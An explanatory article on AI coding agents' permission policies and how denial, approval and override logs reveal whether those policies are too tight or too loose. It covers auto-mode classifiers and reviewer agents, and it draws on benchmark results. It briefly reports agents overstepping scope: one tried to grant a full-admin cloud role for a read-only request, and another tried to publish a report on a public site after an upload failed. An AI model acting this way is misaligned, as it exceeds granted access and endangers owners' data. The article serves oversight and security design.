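# Detecting errors in AI agents' permission policies from records of denials, approvals and overrides

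## What is an agent's permission policy, and when is it too loose or too tight?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools to do things like read and edit files, run commands, query databases and send messages. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which of these calls may go ahead, which need a person's consent and which are forbidden. The rules for this are the agent's permission policy. They contain mistakes, as access rules for employees always have, and the mistakes leave traces. For example, an agent is blocked from doing something its task plainly required, a person approves the same request forty times, or a permission goes unused for a year. Security researchers were using such traces to find errors in employees' access rules well before agents existed, and agents now produce them in large numbers.

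### The policy in force and the policy the owner wants

A permission policy is a function. Its input is a request that specifies who is asking, what action they want to take, on what resource, and in what context (the task, the machine, the time, and the session so far). Its output is one of three decisions.

policy(requester, action, resource, context) → allow, ask or deny

UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a university lecture on setting up coding agents, has a compact example that includes these three rules:

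```
allow   Bash(git status*)
ask     Bash(git push*)
deny    Read(~/.ssh/**)
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands. The first rule lets the agent check the state of a code repository without approval. The second requires a person's approval before the agent sends work to a shared copy of the repository, and the third blocks its file-reading tool from the folder that holds the user's private keys. A default applies to every request that no rule matches.

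The policy in force is the set of rules as configured, including defaults. The intended policy is what the owner would decide on each request if they considered it with full information. Owners hardly ever write this down in full. The owner of the three rules above presumably wants the agent to stay away from the private keys altogether, but the third rule covers only one tool. The policy in force therefore differs from the intended one when a shell command opens the same file.

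They can disagree in two ways:

| | Intended policy allows | Intended policy denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy in force allows** | correct | wrong allow |
| **Policy in force denies** | wrong block | correct |

A policy is too tight if it wrongly blocks many requests and too loose if it wrongly allows many. It can be both at once, on different requests. Raw counts are a poor guide to harm, since wrongly blocking a harmless command a hundred times wastes some time, while wrongly allowing a single command may destroy a production database.

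"Ask" has no row in the table because it only postpones the decision. Once somebody answers, the request falls into one of the four cells like any other. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, warns that an agent that asks too often causes "consent fatigue", in which its user learns to click "allow" just to keep the work moving.

Whether a policy is too loose or too tight depends on its owner. The same settings can be close to what one owner intends and far too loose for another. The instructor who gave the UT Austin lecture publishes the settings from their own laptop, which allow every shell command except those that match about twenty patterns for classic disasters. They justify this by saying that everything they care about is already committed and pushed elsewhere, and that they review the changes afterwards. They also tell students not to start with these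 settings.

An excess permission is one that an agent (or a person) holds but that the intended policy would not give. It is a fault even if the holder never uses it, because it breaks the principle of least privilege, an old rule of security design under which every user and program should hold only the permissions its work needs. Permissions determine how much damage is possible if the model misreads an instruction, hostile text on a web page steers it, or a thief gets hold of its credentials, so an excess permission creates risk before any of these happens. For this reason, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, want evaluations to cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour that testers observe.

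Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes a near miss of this kind. A user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, but an automatic check blocked it. If the grant had gone through, the role's holder could have used it only to read bills for years, and no entry in the access log (the record of requests and how each one was decided) would have looked wrong.

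### Roles and attributes

Organisations with thousands of users write rules that cover many of them at once. Role-based access control (RBAC) gives permissions to roles and assigns those roles to people or agents. An agent with the "release engineer" role, for example, might be allowed to read the source code, run the tests and publish a new version. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses rules based on attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Such a rule might let an agent edit a customer's record only while a support ticket is open, and only if the customer is in the same region as the employee the agent is working for.

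Roles are easy to list and review, but they are coarse. NIST counts broad role-based entitlements among the problems that its field has never quite solved, and expects agents to make them worse. Attributes allow finer distinctions but make a policy harder to understand quickly. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft for public comment, names an attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, as suitable for agents. The standard represents the whole policy as one graph of users, objects and attributes, and lets events trigger changes to the policy. The coding-agent rules above are closer to attribute-based than to role-based access control, since they test properties of the action.

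### The layers of a coding agent

On a developer's machine, several mechanisms together determine the permission policy in effect. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have mostly the same mechanisms but arrange them differently.

The effect of a policy's written rules depends on the order in which the agent product checks them. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if another rule is more specific. A deny rule on all `aws` commands therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule covers exactly that command. Docker's *Permissions*, the manual for another agent product, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. If both products have an allow rule for every `git` command and an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code will ask before pushing, while Docker's agent will push without asking. In Claude Code, the program surrounding the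 model enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

The sandbox is a layer beneath the permission rules. The operating system enforces it around shell commands and the processes they start, limiting which files they can write and which network addresses they can reach, whatever the text of the command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. On a developer's machine, Codex starts with the sandbox on, network access off and writing limited to the active workspace. Anthropic's Claude Code starts with the sandbox off. Even when a user turns it on, the agent's own file tools run outside it and follow the permission rules.

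A policy can also require the agent to ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the earlier default was to ask before every file write and shell command. The user's answer can change the policy as well as settle the request. If a user approves `npm test` with the option "don't ask again", this saves a rule allowing `npm test` followed by anything, which applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository.

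Users also write allow rules by hand, often broad ones. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created at least one allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an interpreter will run whatever code it receives.

The newest layer is an automatic classifier, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode and made it the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, pointing among other things to the 97 per cent of prompts that users approve. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out a fixed order of decision, with some exceptions at each step:

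1. Deny, ask and allow rules that match the action resolve it at once. Claude Code first sets aside any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since such a rule would let commands skip the review.
2. Read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory go through.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. In its standard form it does not receive tool outputs, so hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach it directly, but it also misses facts that appear only in those outputs. It treats the working directory and the remote copies that the repository had when the session began as trusted, and every other destination as external until someone lists it. By default, it therefore blocks a push to another repository owned by the user's company,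 which will be a mistake for many owners.

Anthropic's classifier has four ranked tiers. Hard-deny rules block an action regardless of what the user wants. Soft-deny rules also block actions, but a listed exception or an explicit instruction from the user can override them. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Users can also tighten the policy during a conversation. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the transcript at each check. If the program drops that message when it condenses a long conversation, the policy can change mid-session without anyone editing a rule.

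Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes after the user approves one action. An unattended run usually can't ask a user, so the action does not happen and the agent carries on with something else.

Codex's counterpart is a reviewer agent that looks only at requests that already needed approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox get no extra review. The reviewer checks for data leaving the organisation, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. It requires sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk actions, and it denies critical ones even if the user has authorised them. If too many mundane requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends fixing the boundary first. In effect, this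 treats many such referrals as evidence of an error in the policy.

### The records these layers leave

Each layer leaves its own kind of record.

| Record | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Allowed call | A rule, a default or the classifier lets a request through |
| Denial | A rule, the classifier or the sandbox blocks a request |
| Approval or rejection | A person answers a request that the policy referred to them |
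| Override | A person sets a block aside through a sanctioned exception, for example by marking a blocked action for retry |
| Rule added by the user | A person chooses "don't ask again" or edits the settings |
| Permission never used | No event; an analyst compares the permissions held with the calls made over some period |

Some blocks leave no record in the denial log. For example, when a deny rule in Claude Code covers a whole tool, the program hides that tool from the model, so the model never tries to call it, even if the task needs it.

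According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's record of a permission decision includes the tool's name, an identifier for the call, whether the call was accepted or rejected, the source of the decision, the time and the session. These fields are enough to count decisions but give little help in diagnosing errors. By default the record omits the command, so an administrator can see that somebody rejected a shell command but not which one. The source field distinguishes one-time approvals from lasting ones, and explicit rejections from prompts the user dismissed. However, most automatic decisions share the value "config", which covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the active mode and earlier grants in the session, with no indication of which one applied. It also covers some cases where the prompt failed to work. None of the six documented values identifies the classifier.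 In interactive use, once a user has chosen "don't ask again", every later call under the saved rule is also recorded as "config", so only the first event shows that a person granted the permission.

To find a faulty rule, an analyst needs a record of the full request, including the requester, the action with its arguments, the resource and the task at hand. The record should also identify the rule, person or classifier that made the decision, and the version of the policy in force at the time. The requester can be hard to record. NIST notes that many people run agents under their own user accounts, and in that case an analyst cannot tell from the log whether the agent or its owner took an action.

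A reason helps most, because it preserves part of the intended policy. Each sample rule in the configuration that OpenAI (2026) describes for its own staff has a written justification, such as "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI." A later reader can check the rule against its justification. OpenAI also uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where the rollout still needs tuning.

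### Why an agent's needs are hard to fix in advance

When setting an employee's permissions, the owner can at least start from a job description, but an agent usually gets a goal and chooses how to reach it. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party and needs a permission that the first does not. The assistant may not know which route it will take until it has seen some intermediate results, and by then its owner has already granted the permissions. In a similar case at Anthropic, an upload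 to an internal drive failed, and the agent pursued the same goal by trying to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which required a different permission. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user.

Employees improvise too, so agents differ from them only in degree. But the difference affects which permissions count as excess. An agent may need a permission for a legitimate task even if it never used that permission in its previous fifty runs. It may also have used a permission every day to do a task in a way its owner would never have chosen.

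## What can a log show about a policy, and what can it not show?

An access log gives a skewed view of a policy because it contains only requests made while the current rules applied. It records what the policy decided about each request, but not whether the decision was right. *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026), a dissertation on identity and access management (managing who may use what in a company), reduces a log entry to four fields: who asked, for which object, for what action, and whether the request was permitted or denied. An analyst looking for errors also needs to know what the owner would have answered, and has to infer it.

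### What follows from each kind of entry

A denial is weak evidence that the requester should have the access. According to *Possible Causes of Silent Denials*, in Fedora Linux's security documentation, applications and the libraries they use often probe for more access than their tasks require, and many of the resulting denials are harmless. Repeated denials of the same request are better evidence that the policy is wrong to block it, but Kern points out that somebody still has to weigh the lost work against the security gained.

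An allowed call is even less informative, because correct and wrong allows produce identical entries. If an employee uses an excess permission every day, the log entries look like normal work. Kern concludes that access logs cannot reveal excess permissions of this kind.

An unused permission is only a candidate for removal, since later work may still need it.

It is therefore much easier to notice where a policy is too tight than where it is too loose. A wrong block produces a log entry and often a complaint, because the work stops and the person who needs it done can ask for the permission. After a wrong allow, the work continues. Kern describes the same imbalance among managers who review their staff's permissions. If they wrongly revoke one, an employee soon can't do a task, but if they wrongly confirm one, nothing happens unless somebody abuses it. An owner who corrects only the errors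 they notice will mostly loosen the policy.

Kern nevertheless thinks that access logs are most valuable for finding excess permissions, because unused ones are easy to list in bulk while denials need interpretation. That is fair for permissions that people have accumulated and forgotten, but a list of unused permissions omits the excess ones in daily use and doesn't show how much harm an unused one could do. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much privilege the defences around AI agents leave open, argues that an ordinary run never exercises the privilege that matters, so that privilege "appears in no log".

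### Why a denial rate says little

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, and its owner would refuse 1 per cent of them. The gate, meaning the rules or classifiers that decide whether to allow each request, blocks 90 per cent of these unwanted requests and 1 per cent of the wanted ones.

| | Wanted | Unwanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 99 | 90 | 189 |
| **Allowed** | 9,801 | 10 | 9,811 |
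| **Total** | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 denials, 99 (52 per cent) are wrong. If only 0.1 per cent of requests were unwanted, the same gate would block 9 of the 10 unwanted requests and about 100 of the 9,990 wanted ones, so about 92 per cent of its denials would be wrong. Someone reading those denials would probably decide that the gate was broken, even though it would still block the same shares of wanted and unwanted requests as before.

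In general, let *b* be the share of requests that are unwanted, *d* the share of unwanted requests that the gate blocks, and *f* the share of wanted requests that it blocks. Then:

denial rate = b·d + (1 − b)·f

share of denials that are wrong = (1 − b)·f / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The denial rate in the log is a single number that depends on three unknowns, so many different policies fit it. The 189 denials above could equally have come from an agent that made 210 unwanted requests and a gate that blocked 90 per cent of those and nothing else. In that case every denial is correct, and the policy's only errors are the 21 unwanted requests it allowed.

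Real gates can have a much higher *f*. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a gate that compares an agent's tool calls with a plan of its task. The gate blocked or flagged malicious calls in 89.4 per cent of 1,776 checks. It also flagged 13.9 per cent of benign calls, even in a variant that let the agent read local files without a check. If the gate in the example had those two rates and 1 per cent of requests were unwanted, about 94 per cent of the flagged calls would be wanted.

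The researchers could calculate these rates and find out which checks were at fault because they knew which calls were malicious. Of 35 benign calls that the gate flagged on their development tasks, 26 had broken a requirement about the order of steps, 7 used a tool missing from the plan, and 2 went beyond the permitted scope. The ordering requirement is the obvious one to fix first. In a deployed gate's log, where nobody has marked the benign calls, the same tally would show which check fires most often, but that might be the check that catches the most attacks.

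### Permissions that nobody has used

How much does non-use prove? Let *p* be the probability that a task needs a given permission. If tasks are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them go by without a single use is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

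An agent that has not used a permission in 50 runs may still need it in up to 6 per cent of its tasks. After 300 runs without a use, the limit is 1 per cent. If the agent does 1,000 tasks a month, removing the permission could still cause up to ten failures a month.

A need that arises once a year is harder to detect. Kern gives the example of an office employee who submits a balance sheet annually. Similarly, an agent that does 100 tasks a day might need access to the ledger for all of them on the last day of the financial year and for none on any other day. Over a 90-day window that excludes that day, it completes 9,000 tasks without using the ledger, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.03 per cent for the share of tasks that need it. The true share over the year is 0.27 per cent, about eight times higher. The rule fails because it assumes the tasks are independent, whereas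 here the need falls entirely on one day. Giving the agent more tasks in the same 90 days would push the calculated limit even further below the true share. The window has to include the date, and if the date could be any day of the year, a 90-day window misses it about three times out of four.

Medical reviewers have long had to deal with zero counts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, tells them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. Thoroughness is hard to judge from access logs. Kern notes that operating systems and databases often log in detail but higher-level applications tend to log less, and that privacy law may restrict the use of such logs because they allow employers to monitor their staff. Coding agents' log entries can also lack necessary detail. Claude Code leaves out the command text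 by default, and without it an analyst can't tell whether the agent has ever used a permission for one particular command.

A log of the permissions an agent used also doesn't establish which ones it needed. A task may have several minimal sets of permissions, each of which is enough to complete the task but would not be if any permission were removed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found more than one minimal set for 3.2 per cent of the Google tasks and for roughly 30 to 33 per cent of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data. The alternative sets always authorised different operations. An agent that holds two such sets may use only one, and its owner may prefer that it keep the other.

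### Retries, silence and missing outcomes

Repeated attempts distort the counts. If the agent in the worked example tries each wrongly blocked request three times and each unwanted one once, the log shows 387 denials instead of 189, and the share that are wrong rises from 52 to 77 per cent, although neither the policy nor the work has changed. Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row, which limits this inflation but doesn't remove it.

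Counts can also be too low. SELinux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel, checks what each process does against a central policy and logs its denials. *Where to find SELinux permission denial details*, from the Linux distribution Gentoo, warns that the kernel may suppress entries when too many arrive at once. It also warns that one denial often leads to others and that many have nothing to do with the fault under investigation. Counting distinct requests within a session is better than counting entries, but an agent often rewrites a command between attempts, so the analyst has to decide whether two different commands amount to the same request.

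People and agents also stop asking for what the policy refuses. Suppose the users behind the 99 wrongly blocked requests give up. Next month's log contains 90 denials, all correct, and the policy appears to have improved, even though it is just as strict and the 99 pieces of work remain undone. Some requests never arise, as when Claude Code hides a forbidden tool from the model.

One denial can keep many others out of the log. Fedora describes a program that is not allowed to read a directory or the files in it. When SELinux enforces its policy, the program fails at the directory, and the log records only that denial. An administrator who fixes that rule then finds the next denial, and so on through the files. Policy writers can also set SELinux not to log denials they expect, which sometimes hides a real failure.

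Outcomes are missing more systematically, because a blocked request never has one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem while working for a company that made small loans. A model stricter than the loan officers was easy to test, because the officers had granted the loans it would refuse and the repayment data showed who had defaulted. But where the model would have lent and the officers had refused, there was no repayment data. Similarly, the owner of a permission policy can look up which past calls a stricter rule would have blocked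 and what came of them, but has no such evidence for the calls that a looser rule would newly allow.

Even with outcomes missing, a log can set limits on how much a new rule would change the number of errors. Suppose a proposed rule would allow 120 of the 189 requests that the current policy blocked, and would change nothing else. Its effect could range from adding 120 wrong allows, if all 120 requests are unwanted, to removing 120 wrong blocks, if all are wanted. Past outcomes can't narrow that range without further assumptions, and the range widens as the new rule allows more of the blocked requests. D’Amour derives the general form, in which the width also depends on how bad the owner considers a wrong block compared with a wrong allow.

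Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around this problem by using differences between decision-makers. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have kept in custody, which reveals outcomes for those defendants. Human approvers of agents' requests presumably differ too, but a fixed deny rule gives the same answer every time, so it provides no lenient decisions to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that reweighting the allowed cases and other standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions.

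For agents, outcomes are observed for only some of the calls that were allowed. A lender eventually notices a default, but if an agent is allowed to read a personnel file it should not see, that wrong allow may have no noticeable consequence.

### Collecting the missing evidence

The most direct way to see what a policy suppresses is to stop enforcing it for a while and log what it would have blocked. SELinux can do this in permissive mode. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode* explains that the system then denies nothing and records each would-be denial only once. In Fedora's directory example, the log now contains an entry for the directory and one for each file, so the administrator sees the whole chain at once. The requests also go ahead, so they have outcomes. Users have no reason to give up, although those who gave up earlier may need to be told that the block is off.

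Running a policy in observe-only mode removes its protection. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* warns that switching a whole machine to permissive mode puts all of it at risk, and recommends limiting the mode to a single process. For an agent, the equivalent is to relax one rule in a disposable environment and leave the rest in force, especially those against irreversible actions. Denial counts from the two modes are not comparable, because SELinux logs every repeated denial in enforcing mode but not in permissive mode. Red Hat mentions a tool, audit2allow, that helps to write a policy from logged denials, but programs do so much needless probing that a policy allowing everything in the log would be too loose. Observe-only mode also gives no information about the calls that the policy already allowed.

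A gentler version is to assign sessions at random to two policies, one stricter than the other. The looser policy lets the owner see outcomes that the stricter one would have hidden. D'Amour explains that pooling the data from both can narrow the uncertainty about a third, untried policy more than comparing it with either one alone. But the owner has to accept whatever unwanted actions the looser policy lets through in the meantime.

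To find actions that a policy wrongly allowed, reviewers have to check allowed actions, and they should choose them at random. If they check only suspicious actions, they will miss the errors nobody suspects and can't estimate how many there are. A random sample can also catch excess permissions that are in use, which a search for unused permissions would miss.

Finding wrongly allowed actions by random sampling takes a lot of reviewing. In the first version of the worked example, 10 of the 9,811 allowed actions are wrong, and a random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 74 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no errors shows only that at most 1 per cent of allowed actions are wrong, which could be 98 of them. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to examine about 2,500 actions, whereas they could read all 189 denials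 in an afternoon. Sampling dangerous kinds of action more heavily makes better use of their time, provided the analyst corrects for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate. Reviewers also need the context of each action, and they can make mistakes.

A tester can plant requests instead of waiting for a rare event. The owner first decides which of these requests are wanted and which are unwanted, then the tester sends them to the gate and counts the errors. *Ajar* does this by presenting defences with calls that the agent did not make in its run, which reveals privileges that ordinary use never would. Researchers have tested human approvers the same way, mixing harmful commands in with the others they were asked to approve.

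Planted requests also help with the unknowns in the denial rate. Once tests have supplied *d* and *f*, the share of real requests that are unwanted follows from the log:

b = (denial rate − f) / (d − f)

With a denial rate of 1.89 per cent and the example's values of 90 and 1 per cent, this gives the correct answer of 1 per cent. However, the estimate is sensitive to errors in *f*. If testing gives an *f* of 1.5 per cent instead of 1, the estimate drops to 0.44 per cent. The method also assumes that the planted requests resemble the real ones, and testers can plant only the kinds of request they have thought of. The tests must be safe even if the gate lets one through, for example by using dummy files and accounts.

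The remaining method is replay. In one form, an analyst runs a proposed rule over last month's requests to see which decisions change. This takes little effort and shows exactly how the rule would have treated each request. But if the new rule blocks an agent's third call, the agent would have done something else next, so the later entries in that session don't show what would have happened under the rule.

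The other kind of replay runs the whole task again under the new policy. *PRISM* (2026), a method for trimming agents' tool permissions, criticises earlier work on deriving roles from past permissions for not doing this. Those earlier methods assume the historical record is trustworthy and try to fit it, without checking whether a task can still succeed after some permissions are removed. A newly deployed agent also has no history to fit. Zhou and Zhang describe SkillScope, a system that replays tasks to judge whether the actions in an agent's reusable packages of instructions and code exceed the permissions the task needs.

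Rerunning tasks requires a copy of the environment in which mistakes do no harm, and enough repetitions to allow for an agent that takes a different route each time. By the rule of three, 300 successful replays without a permission are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent on tasks of that kind. The owner also learns nothing from them about a year-end task that is not in the set. A failed replay is harder to interpret, because the task may need the permission or the agent may have missed another available route. Even if the task does need the permission, the owner may prefer that the agent not do the task.

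## Do an agent's blocked actions show that its policy is too tight?

A denial rate does not show whether an agent's policy is too tight, because many different policies could produce the same rate. One team at Gusto, a business-software company, found a denial by Claude Code's auto mode in roughly 10 per cent of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck (2026), in an article on Anthropic's site, *Running auto mode in production*, reads this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks". An engineer tired of interruptions could cite the same figure as evidence that the classifier is too strict. *AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, treats denials as part of normal operation, since the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options.

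To learn what denials indicate about a policy, researchers need tasks for which they already know whether an agent can finish without breaking the policy.

### The same tasks under three policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built such a test and named it Boundary-Bench. It takes the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs such as compiling a program or configuring a web server, and runs them under three nested policies:

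- Control: the agent runs as root (the administrator account), with an open network and a writable filesystem.
- Non-root: the agent runs as an ordinary user, and nothing else changes.
- Strict (the paper's name for it is "NIST-derived high"): the agent is an ordinary user with no way to regain privileges. It can write only to its working, temporary and cache folders, and it can reach only 205 listed domains.

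The operating system enforces the limits, and nobody tells the agent about them. When the agent hits a limit, it gets an ordinary error, such as a refused web request or a message that the filesystem is read-only. Twelve pairs of a model and a harness (the program that runs the model as an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex) attempted every task three times under each policy, for a total of 3,204 trials per policy.

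A strict enough policy can make a task impossible, so the researchers replayed each task's published reference solution under the strict policy. It still worked for 50 tasks. For the other 39, they tried to write a new solution using only permitted operations, for example by installing software in the working folder instead of system-wide. They succeeded for 32. The remaining seven have requirements that conflict with the policy. Six require the agent to install or configure something in a read-only part of the system, and the seventh needs a file from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which is not among the 205 permitted domains.

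Every pair succeeded less often and cost more under the strict policy. Across all 89 tasks, the success rate fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), while cost rose by between 16 per cent (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167 per cent (Grok 4.5). Some of the loss of success was unavoidable, because seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict policy. Without those tasks, the success rate fell by between 2.4 and 13.5 points. Three trials per task are too few to rank models with similar results.

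On the 82 feasible tasks, the runs ended as follows:

| Policy | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Agents hardly ever gave up because of the policy. They either kept working until time ran out or finished with a solution that failed the check. Some of the failed solutions were actually fine, because the official checks for five tasks covered only the places where an administrator would have put the results. In one of these tasks, agents under the strict policy built the SQLite database program in their own folder and scored zero. After the researchers extended the check to include that folder, 80.6 per cent of the trials passed.

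To see where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each with the strict policy and 100 times each without it. Under the strict policy, success held at about 84 per cent for building a C compiler but fell from 90 to 29 per cent for training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The researchers read all 200 strict-policy runs and attributed 97 per cent of the increase to the agent abandoning the blocked path and constructing a permitted alternative, by building its tools from source or finding substitute data. An owner who looked only at failures would have missed the higher cost on the compiler task.

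### Where the denials fell

Under the strict policy, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records contained at least one denial. That share depended heavily on whether the policy still allowed a way to complete the task.

| Tasks | Trials with at least one denial | Denials per trial | Share of the 675 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution still works | 14.4% | 0.95 | 24% |
| Another route needed | 51.6% | 3.81 | 58% |
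| No permitted route | 67.8% | 10.18 | 18% |

Denials became more common as the policy closed off more of the task (second column), which supports the idea that they point to tightness. But 82 per cent of the trials with a denial were on tasks that the agent could have finished inside the policy (last column), which is evidence against it. Denials might be most expected on impossible tasks, yet about a third of those trials recorded none, which can happen when an agent foresees a limit and never tests it.

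Failing trials also don't always have more denials than passing ones. On the tasks that needed another route, failing trials averaged 5.88 denials and passing trials 2.20. On the tasks whose reference solution still worked, passing trials averaged more denials than failing ones (1.04 against 0.67). Davidovich and colleagues call these "diagnostic associations, not causes". A hard task can produce both more denials and more failures, and an agent that is doing badly for some other reason may try more actions and so be denied more often.

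The type of limit matters even more for the number of denials. Trials that hit the network limit had an average of 10.5 network denials each. The equivalent averages were 1.4 for privilege denials and exactly one for filesystem denials. Network denials therefore made up 90.5 per cent of the total, but the researchers estimate that 62 per cent of them were repeat attempts on a destination already blocked in the same trial. One trial included 86 repeat attempts on the same destination. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, so many of these repeats may not have come from the model. Counting trials instead of denials gives a more even split, with 500 trials having a network denial, 283 a privilege denial and 158 a filesystem denial.

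Raw denial counts can be a poor guide to which restriction does the most harm. Averaged over the twelve pairs and all 89 tasks, success fell by about 12 points under the non-root policy, which removed the agent's administrator rights, and by only about 2 more under the strict policy, which added network and filesystem limits. Yet the complete records contain 482 denials under the non-root policy and 5,800 under the strict one. An administrator who reviewed the most frequent denials first would have started with the network limits, even though the loss of administrator rights caused most of the drop in success.

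### What agents do after a block

How often an agent repeats a blocked action depends partly on the message that comes with the block. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters as customer-service agents, with a gate that checked each call against formal rules. When agents were told only that the call had not gone through, they made 983 blocked calls while attempting 620 distinct actions. One model tried each denied action 1.9 times on average. When the message gave the broken rule and a hint, the agents made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent.

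*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of delivering a denial on 70 cases chosen because they triggered one. Of the cases with a denial, 56 per cent had at least one more when the agent received a full explanation, compared with 70 per cent with a generic "denied" and 77 per cent with silence. Agents still completed the user's task in 50, 32.5 and 34.9 per cent of these cases respectively. The samples are small, but the rules were identical throughout, so an owner can apparently lower the denial count by rewording an error message.

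Recovery also varies with the model and the gate. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with simulated airline and retail customers. Of the trials with a denial, 76.5 per cent (airline) and 82.4 per cent (retail) still succeeded. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used an earlier version of the same benchmark with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The success rate after a block was 21 per cent at best and close to zero in the harder retail tasks, while the whole checking arrangement used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The gap may reflect the gates as well as the models, because Palumbo's gate applied fixed rules, whereas in Sah's experiment the small model also checked its own proposals. Still, a policy that leaves a strong agent plenty of ways to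 complete its task can look far too tight when a weak agent works under it.

Some products also tell the agent how to behave after a denial. When OpenAI's reviewer agent explicitly denies an action, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Codex may then continue with a "materially safer alternative" or stop and ask the user. It gets no special guidance after an ordinary sandbox error. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer saw 720 of them and denied 7, after which Codex found a safer path in 4 cases and stopped to ask in 3. The system also ends a run after repeated denials, so its log could never contain 86 attempts to reach one destination. Denial counts from products with different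 stopping rules are therefore not comparable, even if the products block the same things.

### A way to read denials

These results suggest a procedure that uses denials to choose what to investigate and leaves the verdict to other evidence.

1. Group the denials by task and by the rule that caused them, and count sessions instead of log entries.
2. For each group, find out whether the agent can do the task inside the policy.
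3. Run the task in a test environment with only that rule relaxed, and compare success, cost and unwanted actions.
4. Label the group as a rule fault, a needless route or a correct block.

Grouping denials reduces the work considerably. In Boundary-Bench, five tasks accounted for just over half of all denials, and 14 of the 88 tasks with usable records had none. Separating policy decisions from breakdowns in the gate also helps. In the experiments by Sankar and colleagues, the gate stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software that connected it to the benchmark.

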